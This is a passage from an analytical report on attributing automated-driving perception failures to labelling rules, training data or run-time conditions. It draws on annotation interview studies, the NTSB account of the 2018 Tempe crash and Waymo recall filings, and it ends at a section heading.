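The counterfactual test cannot always trace a single error to one stage, because it may identify two stages or none. Suppose a detector gives "pedestrian" a score of 0.44 when the threshold is 0.50. If corrected labels would raise the score by 0.08 and a better image would raise it by 0.10, either repair would remove the error, so the test identifies both stages. If each repair would raise the score by only 0.04, the error would disappear only if both were made, so the test identifies neither stage.

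Total error counts can hide interactions between stages. If ten errors disappear after either repair alone and another ten disappear only after both, each repair removes ten errors by itself and the two together remove twenty. The totals would be the same if the stages did not interact and each repair fixed ten different errors. Developers should therefore record the result for each image under each combination of repairs.

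Random variation in training also makes it harder to attribute one network's error to its labels. If eight of ten networks trained on the old labels get an image wrong, and only three of ten trained on corrected labels do, correcting the labels probably made the error less likely. This result doesn't prove that the old labels caused the error in the vehicle's network, since some networks trained on the old labels get the image right and some trained on the corrected labels get it wrong.

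### Records that make the tests possible

A developer can only undo a change if there is a record of what came before it.

| Test | Records to keep |
|---|---|
| Repair the specification | Dated versions of the definition and instructions, and the version used for each label |
| Repair the data | The exact training set, annotators' identities, labels before and after correction, training code, settings and random seeds |
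| Repair the run-time input or a component | Raw sensor readings, sensor calibration, model and software versions, and each component's output with its scores |
| Score any repair | The reference labels, the rule behind them and the result for every test image |

If a vehicle saves only its final list of objects, engineers cannot later rerun the same model on a clearer image of the same scene. They can partly make up for this by adding known faults to good recordings. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles (2026)* describes 94 routines that add faults to camera, laser scanner and radar data and record the type and severity of the fault in every frame. Engineers can then score a diagnostic method against faults whose cause is certain.

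Some records take much less computation to make during training than afterwards. Tracing a prediction to training examples usually takes one or two extra passes through the whole training set. *Traceprop (2026)* avoids these passes by saving compressed copies of the gradients that training computes and normally discards. So far, the evidence for this approach comes from language models.

An outside investigator depends on what the developer discloses. According to *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints (2025)*, tracing a prediction to its training data normally requires full access to the model and the details of its training, which outsiders rarely have.

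## What developers and annotators report

Some developers don't have the records that these tests need. In *RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025), the head of research at a supplier to the car industry says, "We couldn't trace which annotation version caused which issue". The paper is one of several interview studies in which developers, and occasionally annotators, describe how they write labelling rules, pass them on and look for the causes of errors.

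### Two studies, one set of interviews

The same group published a companion study, *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025). Both studies report 19 interviews with 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes, and their lists of interviewees match entry by entry, including each person's role and years of experience. Both also quote a machine-learning expert as saying that annotators sometimes don't understand why they are labelling certain things, though the wording of the quotation differs slightly. The two studies are therefore one body of evidence, and their agreement is not independent confirmation.

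The two studies give different dates for the interviews, one from September 2024 to February 2025 and the other from October 2024 to April 2025. The lists contain only 19 different people. One quality expert gave two interviews and was probably counted twice in the total of 20.

Five of the interviews were with researchers at universities or institutes. Three were with an annotation expert, a perception expert and a quality expert at a labelling company. Much of what the studies report about annotators therefore comes from people who manage them, buy their work or study it.

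### Eighteen kinds of annotation error

For the study of annotation errors, Saeeda and colleagues divided the transcripts into about 1,050 passages and coded each for the problems it described. Two researchers did this independently, with a kappa of 0.8. The paper describes this as 80 per cent agreement, but kappa corrects for chance, so raw agreement must have been higher. The coding produced 23 codes for completeness, 18 for accuracy and 23 for consistency. The team then dropped every code that interviewees had mentioned three times or fewer, leaving 18 of the 64.

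Some of the 18 are faults in the data, and others are faults in how people organise the work:

| Group | Faults in the data or labels | Faults in instructions, communication or checks |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Missing attributes; missing edge cases; selection bias; badly synchronised or calibrated sensors | No feedback loop; gaps in privacy and legal compliance |
| Accuracy | Wrong class; wrong bounding box; too much or too little detail; errors driven by human or software bias | Insufficient guidance |
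| Consistency | Disagreement between annotators; labels that don't line up across camera, laser and radar | Ambiguous instructions; annotators who don't know the purpose; misaligned hand-offs; limited review and logging; no common standards |

The kinds of fault on the list overlap. A university researcher recalled doubts about whether annotators should mark a pedestrian on a scooter as relevant, which Saeeda and colleagues present as a missing edge case. As an example of ambiguous instructions, they quote the same researcher on guidelines that didn't define which pedestrians were relevant, and this may well be the same incident. If one annotator labelled the person as a pedestrian and another as a rider, the case would also involve a wrong class and a disagreement between annotators, so someone using the list to count faults in a dataset could count it four times.

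Four senior practitioners, from a carmaker and three suppliers, reviewed the list by questionnaire. The carmaker's safety expert compared it to a catalogue of failure modes, and an engineer at a supplier would use it as a checklist for new labelling projects. They also asked the researchers to merge overlapping categories and to distinguish human mistakes from those caused by tools. The review supports the claim that the list is useful, but it didn't test whether two engineers would put the same wrong label in the same category or find the same cause.

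*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) offers categories that fit the three stages better. It draws on a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects, mostly with text. In the paper's terms, an annotator who ignores a clear rule about scooters makes an error, and the remedy is to retrain the annotator. If the instructions have no such rule, the problem is ambiguity, and the remedy is to rewrite them. If the image is too dark to show the scooter, the problem is impossibility, and the remedy is to reprocess or remove the image. Managers who can't distinguish these problems may punish the wrong people. The paper describes some who treated all disagreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, which would not have fixed a bad rule.

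### From an unclear requirement to a model fault

In *RE for AI in Practice*, Saeeda and colleagues use the same interviews to identify five challenges that make labelling rules hard to write: edge cases, ambiguity, changing requirements, inconsistent requirements and limited resources.

A data scientist pointed out that guidelines can't both be concise and cover every detail, while the labelling company's perception expert objected to making annotators read 140 pages. Requirements also change during a project. The same expert described adding a new property and sending finished batches back for correction. If some batches are never corrected, the dataset contains labels made under two sets of rules. Inconsistency can also arise within one labelling team, when a supervisor changes an annotator's label because the two read the rule differently. Tight budgets make these inconsistencies harder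 to catch. One team cut its manual checks from 10 to 5 per cent of labels, and an interviewee at another company said that fixing errors caused by budget cuts cost three times as much as labelling properly at the start.

Their example of a vague definition is whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. They don't trace its effect on a trained model, but a hypothetical case shows how the fault could spread. Suppose 40 per cent of annotators regard workers standing among traffic cones as part of the roadworks and leave them unlabelled. A detector that learned these proportions would give such workers a score of about 0.6, so with a threshold of 0.7 it would miss them all. An engineer who saw the low scores might blame the lighting. The test would also understate the problem. If the same annotators worked on a test set containing 100 such workers, they would leave about 40 unlabelled,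 and the test would record only about 60 of the 100 misses.

The evidence for the last step, from inconsistent labels to a worse model, is thin. Saeeda and colleagues base their causal chain on remarks by three people. The perception expert said that clear requirements lead to consistent labels, and a machine-learning expert at a carmaker said that vague or changing requirements lead to rework. A research engineer with one year of experience said that poor requirements harm the model's performance. This last claim is plausible, and the experiments with deliberately faulty labels support it in general terms, but no interviewee describes clarifying a rule, retraining the model and finding that a particular fault had disappeared.

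### The same gaps at run time

An earlier study connects the training data to operation. Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023), in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, conducted ten interviews about safety-critical systems, mostly with practitioners in the car and telecommunications industries. A run-time monitor is software that checks a model's inputs or outputs while the system is in use. The researchers found 17 challenges and sorted them into six groups:

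- models whose decisions nobody can explain
- missing conditions for run-time checks
- missing guidelines for selecting data
- the computing cost of monitors
- an unclear design domain
- unsuitable safety standards

Their table marks two of the 17 as affecting both training data and monitors (the text says three). One is that safety standards prescribe processes rather than technical solutions, and the other is the lack of a good measure of variety. An interviewee who had to collect images in varying conditions asked how much of the data should be in darkness, rain or snow. Without an answer in the specification, the team can't tell whether its training set has enough dusk scenes, and it can't program a monitor to save the kinds of scene the set lacks.

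Some firms seem to use monitors to make up for models they can't specify. One function developer objected that this makes safety depend on the monitor alone, when it should depend on the model too. Another interviewee said that using a monitor as a second check on detections lowers the share of real objects the system reports.

Developers of automated driving functions told Heyn and colleagues that they could see only a model's inputs and outputs. When the vehicle behaved wrongly, they couldn't tell whether the error was in classification, planning or execution. They gave a technical reason for this and also a commercial one, that the supplier didn't want to reveal the details.

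### How divided work hides the origin of an error

Carmakers buy systems such as perception software from Tier-1 suppliers, which buy components, data and labels from Tier-2 suppliers. Labelling rules can change at each hand-off. The university researcher who described the scooter case said that carmakers may not share their requirements directly with suppliers, and that the instructions are incomplete or altered by the time annotators receive them. This is an outsider's account, but people inside the companies describe parts of the same process. The labelling company's perception expert said that the company often revises clients' guidelines to make the work more efficient. Labelling data in-house doesn't necessarily help, because teams may explain the rules in meetings and never write them down, according to a machine-learning expert at a carmaker.

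*Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), based on interviews at labelling firms, describes a project in which a Bulgarian team labelled pictures of car accidents using a client's PDF of instructions and examples. A colleague explained the instructions in English, and the person in charge of selecting and briefing the annotators translated them into Arabic for those who knew little English. The team didn't know where the images came from or exactly what the dataset was for. A mistake in such a translation would affect everyone who relied on it, so their labels would still agree with one another.

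Suppose a carmaker's specification states that a person pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian. The supplier leaves this rule out of its summary, so the labelling firm tells annotators to label anyone with a bicycle as a cyclist. The specification is correct and the annotators followed their instructions, so an investigator would need the specification, the supplier's summary and the labelling instructions to find where the rule was lost. The carmaker can keep its definition but needs to make sure that it reaches the annotators.

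*Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 19 people at three carmakers, a supplier and a labelling company. One interviewee's team had found the same type of object labelled as different classes in different images, because hundreds of annotators had interpreted the specification differently. The interviewee considered this a bigger problem than bounding boxes that were a few pixels off. A buyer that outsources labelling has to judge the result from the labelling firm's account of its own process. Another interviewee said that carmakers normally see a supplier's development work only at on-site reviews, because it is the supplier's intellectual property. Some carmakers now look for closer partnerships, which also affect who is responsible for the finished system.

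Even within one organisation, there may be nobody who can trace an error from start to finish. Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, interviewed 16 practitioners at nine organisations, most of them in automotive work. Teams owned individual data sources, models or checks, but no role covered the chain connecting them, so a defect could pass through several stages that each looked correct.

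Automated checks can make a fault even harder to see. An engineer told Gopinath and colleagues that a script couldn't detect misplaced lane markings in laser data, and that there were too many to inspect by hand. The engineer's team instead trained an initial model, ran it on all the data and sent sequences with unusually high errors back for rework. This finds isolated mistakes, but it can also flag correct labels when most labels are wrong. If 90 per cent of people pushing bicycles are labelled "cyclist" and 10 per cent are correctly labelled "pedestrian", the model will flag the correct labels. Reviewers who follow the majority's convention would then make the labels more consistent but less accurate.

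Newer designs make the cause of an error even harder to find. Some developers are replacing separate perception, planning and control software with end-to-end models, which turn sensor data directly into driving actions. One interviewee called this a "pixel to torque" problem, because a wrong action could come from the image, the training data or the model's internals. These models have no separate perception module whose output engineers could correct, so engineers have to run experiments on the whole model.

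Better documentation could at least preserve the history of the labelling rules. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (Peng, Saeeda and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the companies involved agree on a document before labelling starts. Its worked example counts people pushing bicycles or scooters as pedestrians and people riding them as riders. Each batch of labels is marked with the version of the rules used, annotators flag unclear images, and engineers discuss those images with the labelling firm every week. The example is simplified from the real development of an automatic emergency braking system, and the researchers have not yet tested the method in industry.

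### How often each route causes failures

Interviewing even one knowledgeable person can reveal problems that are invisible in the data. A product owner told Gopinath and colleagues that the most violent crashes destroy the in-vehicle hardware that should record them. A team could therefore study 10,000 recorded crashes and still be missing most of the fatal ones. Interviews can also reveal lost label versions and rules that exist only in people's memories.

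The number of people who mention a problem is a poor guide to how many failures it causes. Edge cases came up in 16 of the 19 interviews by Saeeda and colleagues, but the interviewers were asking about difficulties with labelling rules, and people remember unusual cases. Missing feedback loops were among the completeness problems interviewees mentioned most, yet in a later review, four practitioners listed limited feedback loops among the less frequent ones. In the workshop Heyn and colleagues held to check their results, inconsistent labelling ranked as the most pressing annotation problem with five of 31 votes (16 per cent), one more than several other problems received.

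Peng and colleagues matched their proposal to 44 root causes of the 18 kinds of error and found that the document agreed on before labelling addresses 29 of those causes. They take this as a sign that many errors come from poor alignment between companies rather than from careless work. But this count also ignores how often each cause affects labels, so a cause that affects one label in a million counts as much as one that affects one in a hundred.

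Agreement among the automotive studies is also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because all of them have authors at Chalmers University of Technology or the University of Gothenburg, and several share authors and recruited through the Swedish car industry. For instance, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 16 people for *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* and again found requirements that no longer matched the data and models. Most of the studies keep their interviewees anonymous, so readers can't check how many people took part in more than one.

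Saeeda and colleagues call for studies that relate the frequency and severity of each kind of error to model performance. A firm could get a first estimate of how much the labels contribute to its detector's failures by applying the label-repair test described earlier to a random sample of those failures.

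## What crash reports and recalls reveal

People outside a firm can seldom draw a random sample of its failures, so they mostly have to rely on accident investigations and recall filings. These describe a small number of serious failures, some in great detail. One of these failures involved a person pushing a bicycle across a road in the dark.

### Tempe, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle running Uber's automated driving software struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. The main account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates accidents. NTSB investigators used the vehicle's data to work out how the software had classified her at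 each moment and where it predicted she would go.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (from the laser scanner, as in all later rows) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between standing still and the left lane |
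| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, with a collision imminent |

The changes of class mattered because the software used an object's class to predict its movement. It combined a goal typical of the class with the object's earlier positions. It generally gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. An unknown object got no goal, so the software treated it as standing still. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions.

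Two or three seconds of position data would have shown that the woman was walking across the lanes, but the software never used that much data. When it predicted, 3.9 seconds before impact, that she would travel along the left lane, it had held its current classification of her for 0.3 seconds. When it made the same prediction at 2.5 seconds, it had held the classification for 0.1 seconds. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, she would have moved about 40 cm in the first interval and 14 cm in the second.

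At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her, but by 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible. Avoiding her would have taken harder braking than the software's limits allowed. In such cases, the software was designed to hold back braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber had added the delay because it was concerned about false alarms. After that second, the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, because the design did not allow maximum braking just to make a crash less severe. The car hit her at about 39 mph.

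The braking limits were a deceleration of 7 m/s², increasing by no more than 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 m to stop from its speed of 20 m/s. The recorded speeds put the car about 47 m from her 2.5 seconds before impact, so a correct prediction then would have left just enough room to stop. At 1.2 seconds the car was about 22 m away, and the same braking would only have reduced the impact speed to about 35 mph. On these figures, the wrong predictions did more harm than the one-second delay.

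### What the investigation settled

The specification had a gap. According to the NTSB, the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk, and the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". It is less clear how her location affected the classification. The NTSB also describes how the software could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk for anyone it kept classifying as a pedestrian, so the designers had not left jaywalkers out entirely. Engineers may have written a rule that tied the pedestrian class to crosswalks, which would be a specification fault, or a model may have learned the connection from recordings in which nearly everyone on foot was close to a crosswalk, which would be a training-data fault.

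The NTSB's account of the classifier doesn't cover the recordings or labels used to train it, so we can't choose between these explanations or tell whether Uber's annotators labelled people pushing bicycles as cyclists. Suitable recordings may well have existed. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and a one-day count for the NTSB three months after the crash found 66 pedestrians on that stretch of road (a nearby musical event probably raised the number). We don't know whether anyone had selected and labelled such scenes.

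More is known about uncertainty at run time. The software reported no sensor failures, and both the radar and the laser scanner detected something more than five seconds before impact. However, the woman becomes visible in the recording from the driving system's forward camera only about two seconds before impact. She was wearing a dark coat, and her bicycle had no reflectors facing the car. The camera therefore provided little information for most of the approach, which may be one reason the software kept changing how it classified her. The published timeline lists classes without probabilities, so it doesn't show whether two classes had nearly equal scores or each in turn had a high score.

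Two other safeguards were missing. The operator was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The car's maker, Volvo, had fitted automatic emergency braking, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking on, using 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements. The braking avoided a collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it is weak evidence about how well Volvo's system would have recognised the pedestrian.

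The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to a poor safety culture. It also cited the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The system's misclassifications appear only in a separate finding that Uber had not adequately managed the known limits of its software. A count of perception failures based only on statements of probable cause would therefore omit the Tempe crash.

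After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and to allow braking up to the system's limits to make a collision less severe. Neither change corrects a wrong class, but the first makes one less harmful, whether the error came from a rule, the labels or darkness.

### Poles, chains and school buses

In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must file a recall report (a Part 573 report) with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, runs driverless taxis and has filed several. It owns all the affected vehicles and usually repairs them with a software update, in some cases before it files. The form has a field for the cause. In the five Waymo filings discussed first, covering 2024 to June 2026, the company either left this field blank or entered "not reported",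 so any information about the cause has to come from the other fields.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) followed a collision at low speed with a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley. Waymo lists four conditions that all had to hold for such a collision:

- The pole stood within the road, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
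- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- Nothing else near the pole would have made the car keep clear.

Because all four were necessary, either a corrected map or a higher damage score would have prevented the collision. Waymo changed both the map and the software within about two weeks. It wrote that the map work would make the map meet its specifications near poles, which implies that parts of it had not. A missing edge in a map resembles a missing label, since both are faults in data that people or tools prepared before the drive. The low score is harder to classify because Waymo doesn't define it or explain how the software calculates it. The fault could be in the definition, in the training examples or in the estimate for this particular pole.

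Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024. Waymo attributes them either to how its software detected the barrier or to how it then reacted, but doesn't say how many belong to each group. Software that missed a thin chain because the sensors barely registered it would need a quite different repair from software that recognised a gate but predicted it would open. In its public summary, NHTSA (2025) wrote only that the software may cause vehicles to collide with certain barriers.

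The last of the 16 collisions happened on 11 December 2024, after Waymo began releasing the repaired software on 7 November but before the update reached the whole fleet on 26 December. The filing doesn't include the software version that car was running. If it was the old one, the collision is not evidence of whether the repair works.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) links a fault to a specific software change. The cars stopped or were stopping for a school bus with flashing lights, then drove on while the lights were still flashing. Waymo had already programmed its cars not to block priority vehicles such as buses, and this feature had not previously caused the fault. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions, and the software in some cars then calculated that they were blocking the bus. Comparing the two versions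 therefore pointed to the new prediction method. The repair stopped the software from ranking the rule against blocking the bus above the rule to stay stopped for it.

This places the fault after perception, in prediction and planning. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) mentions an earlier recall that also involved prediction, in that case of a towed vehicle's movement. In Tempe, too, the changing classes caused errors in prediction.

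### Flood water and construction zones

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed", and ended up in the water. The failure appears to have been in planning rather than perception.

The word "potentially" allows another explanation. If the software gave a 95 per cent probability that the water was too deep but drove on, the planning rule was at fault. If it gave 5 per cent when the water was obviously too deep, the estimate was wrong, and slowing down may have been a sensible response to it. Waymo doesn't report the estimate. It also doesn't define how deep untraversable water is, so the specification could also have contributed.

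Waymo responded the same day by restricting when and where its cars could drive, using weather controls and changes to its maps. These restrictions narrow the operational design domain and reduce the risk whatever the cause, but they don't help identify it. NHTSA (2026) required an amended report describing the final remedy. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, 2026), so the first restrictions had apparently not been enough.

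Waymo issued a recall over construction zones a month after the one over flooding. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 entries into closed parts of freeways. One car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix without recognising them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo attributes the defect to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone".

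The "and/or" means that the Bay Area cars may have recognised the zone and entered it to avoid something else, failed to recognise it, or done a mixture of both. More labelled pictures of cones would help only if recognition was a problem. Recognition may have failed because the definition of a construction zone was too narrow, the training set contained too few such layouts, or the cones were hard to make out that night.

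Waymo restricted freeway driving in May until it could identify and address the root causes, and resumed freeway service on 25 June. Its original report of 17 June and the amended version of 2 July describe the defect in the same words, and the cause field is blank in both. Only the description of the remedy changed. The new software improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority over other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also introduced new procedures for planned closures and made more use of remote staff.

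### Closed lanes after the repair

The entries resumed in the autumn. Citing the new recall documents, Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo counted eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* (2026) dates the two best-known incidents to 5 November, when three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101, and 6 November, when a car on Interstate 280 tried to pass police who were holding back traffic.

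California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" into active construction zones. The department noted that the latest incidents happened after Waymo had taken corrective action for similar ones in May. CBS News reports that the restriction will stay until Waymo demonstrates that it has taken effective corrective action, with evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations. Waymo could meet this condition by showing good performance, without explaining the earlier failures. Waymo also suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets, while continuing freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel.

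On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. The first, 26E086, concerns closed freeway lanes. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026), Waymo said that in unusual circumstances a car may enter a closed lane and continue driving in it. That description does not include the cause. At the end of November Waymo was still working on a final remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways in the interim.

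The second recall, 26E087, concerns intersections where people direct traffic by hand. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), Waymo's filing describes a crash on 8 May. A car stopped at an officer's signal, but cross traffic then blocked its view of the officer. The intersection appeared clear, and the car moved off and collided with a vehicle coming from behind a large obstruction. Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November, before it filed.

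A federal crash report reposted as Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) probably describes the same event, since the month, the police and the cross traffic match. It records that the car stopped in Austin and "after cross traffic cleared, proceeded into the intersection". Read alone, this sentence might suggest a planning error. The recall adds that the car had lost sight of the officer, which is a run-time limit. But every driver sometimes loses sight of an officer, so the software also needs a rule for how long a signal to stop remains in force. Waymo's developers may have had no such rule, or the software may have failed to apply one. As in Tempe, the car no longer acted on something it had detected a few seconds earlier.

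### What the official accounts leave open

| Case | What the official account names | What it can't rule out | Record that would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | Specification (no provision for jaywalkers), changing run-time classes, planning, supervision | Training data: few or mislabelled people crossing away from crosswalks | Training scenes, labelling rules, class probabilities during the approach |
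| Poles, 2024 (24E-049) | Run-time damage score and a missing map edge | Specification or training data behind the score | Definition of the score, its training examples, a replay with each repair alone |
| Chains and gates, 2025 (25E-034) | Run-time detection or the response to it | Any of the three stages, and planning | Detections and plans for each of the 16 collisions |
| School buses, 2025 (25E084) | Prediction and planning | Missed buses or signals in other violations | Detections and plans for violations after the repair |
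| Flooded road, 2026 (26E026) | Planning | Specification of "untraversable"; a poor run-time estimate of depth | Logged estimate, actual depth, the rule for stopping |
| Construction zones, June 2026 (26E035) | Planning and/or recognition | Specification, training data or run time as the reason for failed recognition | Replays of the 13 entries with one change at a time |
| Closed lanes, November 2026 (26E086) | None; behaviour only | Any of the three stages, and planning | Definition of a closed lane, plus detections and plans for the 11 incidents |
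| Manual traffic control, November 2026 (26E087) | Run time: a blocked view of the officer | Specification of how long a signal lasts; training data; planning | Tracking data for the officer, the rule for hidden officers, related training scenes |

For the last two recalls, the second column is based on press accounts of the filings. Training data does not appear in any row of that column, though it remains a possible cause in most of them. A firm could keep the records listed in the last column, and Waymo may well have many of them. For instance, Waymo could apply the counterfactual repair described earlier to its recordings of the seven Bay Area entries, first with only the new recognition software and then with only the new priorities.

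### How a failed repair changes the diagnosis

When a failure recurs after a repair, the firm may have repaired the wrong thing. How strongly the recurrence supports that conclusion depends on what the repair changed.

Suppose failed recognition and wrong priorities are equally likely causes, and a repair prevents a recurrence 80 per cent of the time if it targets the true cause and never if it targets the other. If the firm repairs only recognition and the failure recurs, the probability that recognition was the cause falls from 50 per cent to 0.1/0.6, or 17 per cent. If it repairs both at once, a recurrence is equally likely under either explanation, and the probability stays at 50 per cent. Waymo's June update addressed both, so the autumn incidents don't help identify which was the cause.

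A recurrence can still make a third explanation more likely. If the probabilities were 45 per cent for recognition, 45 per cent for priorities and 10 per cent for something the update did not touch, a recurrence would raise the third to 0.10/0.28, or 36 per cent. One candidate for this third explanation is a definition that was too narrow. The June recall was about construction zones, while the November one is about closed lanes, a broader category. The police on Interstate 280 were creating what Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, calls a rolling roadblock, which closes a road without any construction. Software built to recognise construction zones could work as specified and still try to pass. But the three cars on Route 101 had entered an ordinary construction closure the day before, so a narrow definition can't explain every incident.

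The June repair may have helped, although the raw counts show little improvement. There were 13 entries within 38 days in spring and 11 incidents within 40 days in autumn. But the fleet had grown, and Waymo had added freeway service in Austin in September, so its cars may have passed many more closures. The incidents were also clustered. The 13 spring entries happened on only three dates, and at least six of the autumn incidents happened on two. When several cars drive into the same closure, that is closer to one failure than to several. To judge the repair, we'd need to know how many separate closures the cars approached in each period and how many they handled correctly.

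In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's school-bus repair had worked, because most of the reported violations came after Waymo said it had installed the update. That alone does not show that the repair failed, because the period after the update was much longer. If the count starts in mid-September 2025, when the faulty release became widespread, there were about two months of school traffic before the repair and ten after. With steady traffic, a repair that cut the violation rate by three quarters would still leave 56 per cent of the violations in the later period.

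The later violations may also have a different cause. The recall covered cars that stopped for a bus and then drove on too early. A car that never recognised the stop arm would commit the same offence, but changing the priorities would not fix that. Waymo discovered the fault while analysing a general rise in cars passing stopped school buses, and it included other improvements around buses in the same update. Investigators who only count violations could conclude that the repair had failed even if it had removed one cause and left another.

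### Which failures reach a filing

Recall filings are a poor sample of perception errors because they cover only failures that someone noticed and the firm decided to treat as a safety defect. If a detector misses a pedestrian for half a second, the miss may do no harm because the radar detects the person or the car was going to stop anyway, and it won't appear in a filing. Repeated failures of one recognisable kind, such as entering construction zones, are probably easier to notice than isolated misses of many different objects, which scattered labelling mistakes might produce. However, a single event was enough to prompt each of the pole and flood recalls.

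The firm also has some control over when it files a recall. Waymo began releasing the repair for chains and gates in November 2024 and filed the recall in May 2025, after a year of discussions with NHTSA. It filed the recall on manual traffic control more than six months after the crash. A monthly count of recalls would therefore partly measure how long such discussions take.

The manufacturer also writes the account. Waymo's engineers presumably know more about the 13 construction-zone entries than "and/or" conveys, but the public has only the company's wording. None of the five filings from 2024 to June 2026 mentions training data, labels or annotators. The labels may still have been faulty, because a model's failure to detect a chain would appear as a software defect with a software remedy whether bad labels or a programming mistake caused it.

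NHTSA's record of the construction-zone recall describes what the vehicle may do, but not whether it recognizes the zone or what it prioritizes (NHTSA, 2026). NHTSA lists the component as self-driving software, as it did for the chains and gates recall, so researchers can't use that category to count failures by stage.

The number of failures also means little without the number of opportunities to fail. Waymo told CBS News that it provides over half a million trips a week on surface streets. Eleven closed-lane incidents in 40 days are very few compared with all those trips, but most trips never go near a closed freeway lane. The published accounts don't report how many closed lanes the cars met in that time. The cars mishandled about one in a thousand if they met 10,000, but about one in nine if they met 100.

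Independent investigations avoid some of these problems, because the manufacturer doesn't write the conclusions. The NTSB (2026) is investigating a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo and the local police are parties to the investigation. Investigators still depend on companies for much of their evidence. In the Tempe case, Uber gave them comprehensive data on the fatal trip, but they would have needed the recordings and labels from before the trip to find out what Uber's classifier had learned about people pushing bicycles.

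## Responsibility under safety standards, contracts and law

Investigators may find the faulty stage and still not know who should be held responsible. In the earlier case, a perception supplier's summary leaves out the carmaker's rule that a person pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian, and the labelling firm's annotators label anyone with a bicycle as a cyclist. Suppose also that one annotator asked about pushed bicycles but a manager there never passed the question on, and that the carmaker accepted the model on a test set with the same wrong labels. The car then mistakes a woman pushing a bicycle for a cyclist, predicts that she will ride on along the lane, and hits her.

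All three firms are causally responsible, because the car would probably have recognised her if the supplier had copied the rule, the manager had forwarded the question or the carmaker had labelled its own test set. Role responsibility is narrower and comes from a job or an agreement. The supplier's job, for example, was to pass on the definition, and the carmaker's was to check what it bought. Moral responsibility, in the sense of deserving blame, depends on what people knew and could have done. The annotators who followed their instructions deserve little or no blame, and the manager deserves more. Legal responsibility depends on statutes, contracts and courts, and it can fall on a carmaker whose own staff all behaved reasonably.

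### What the safety standards cover

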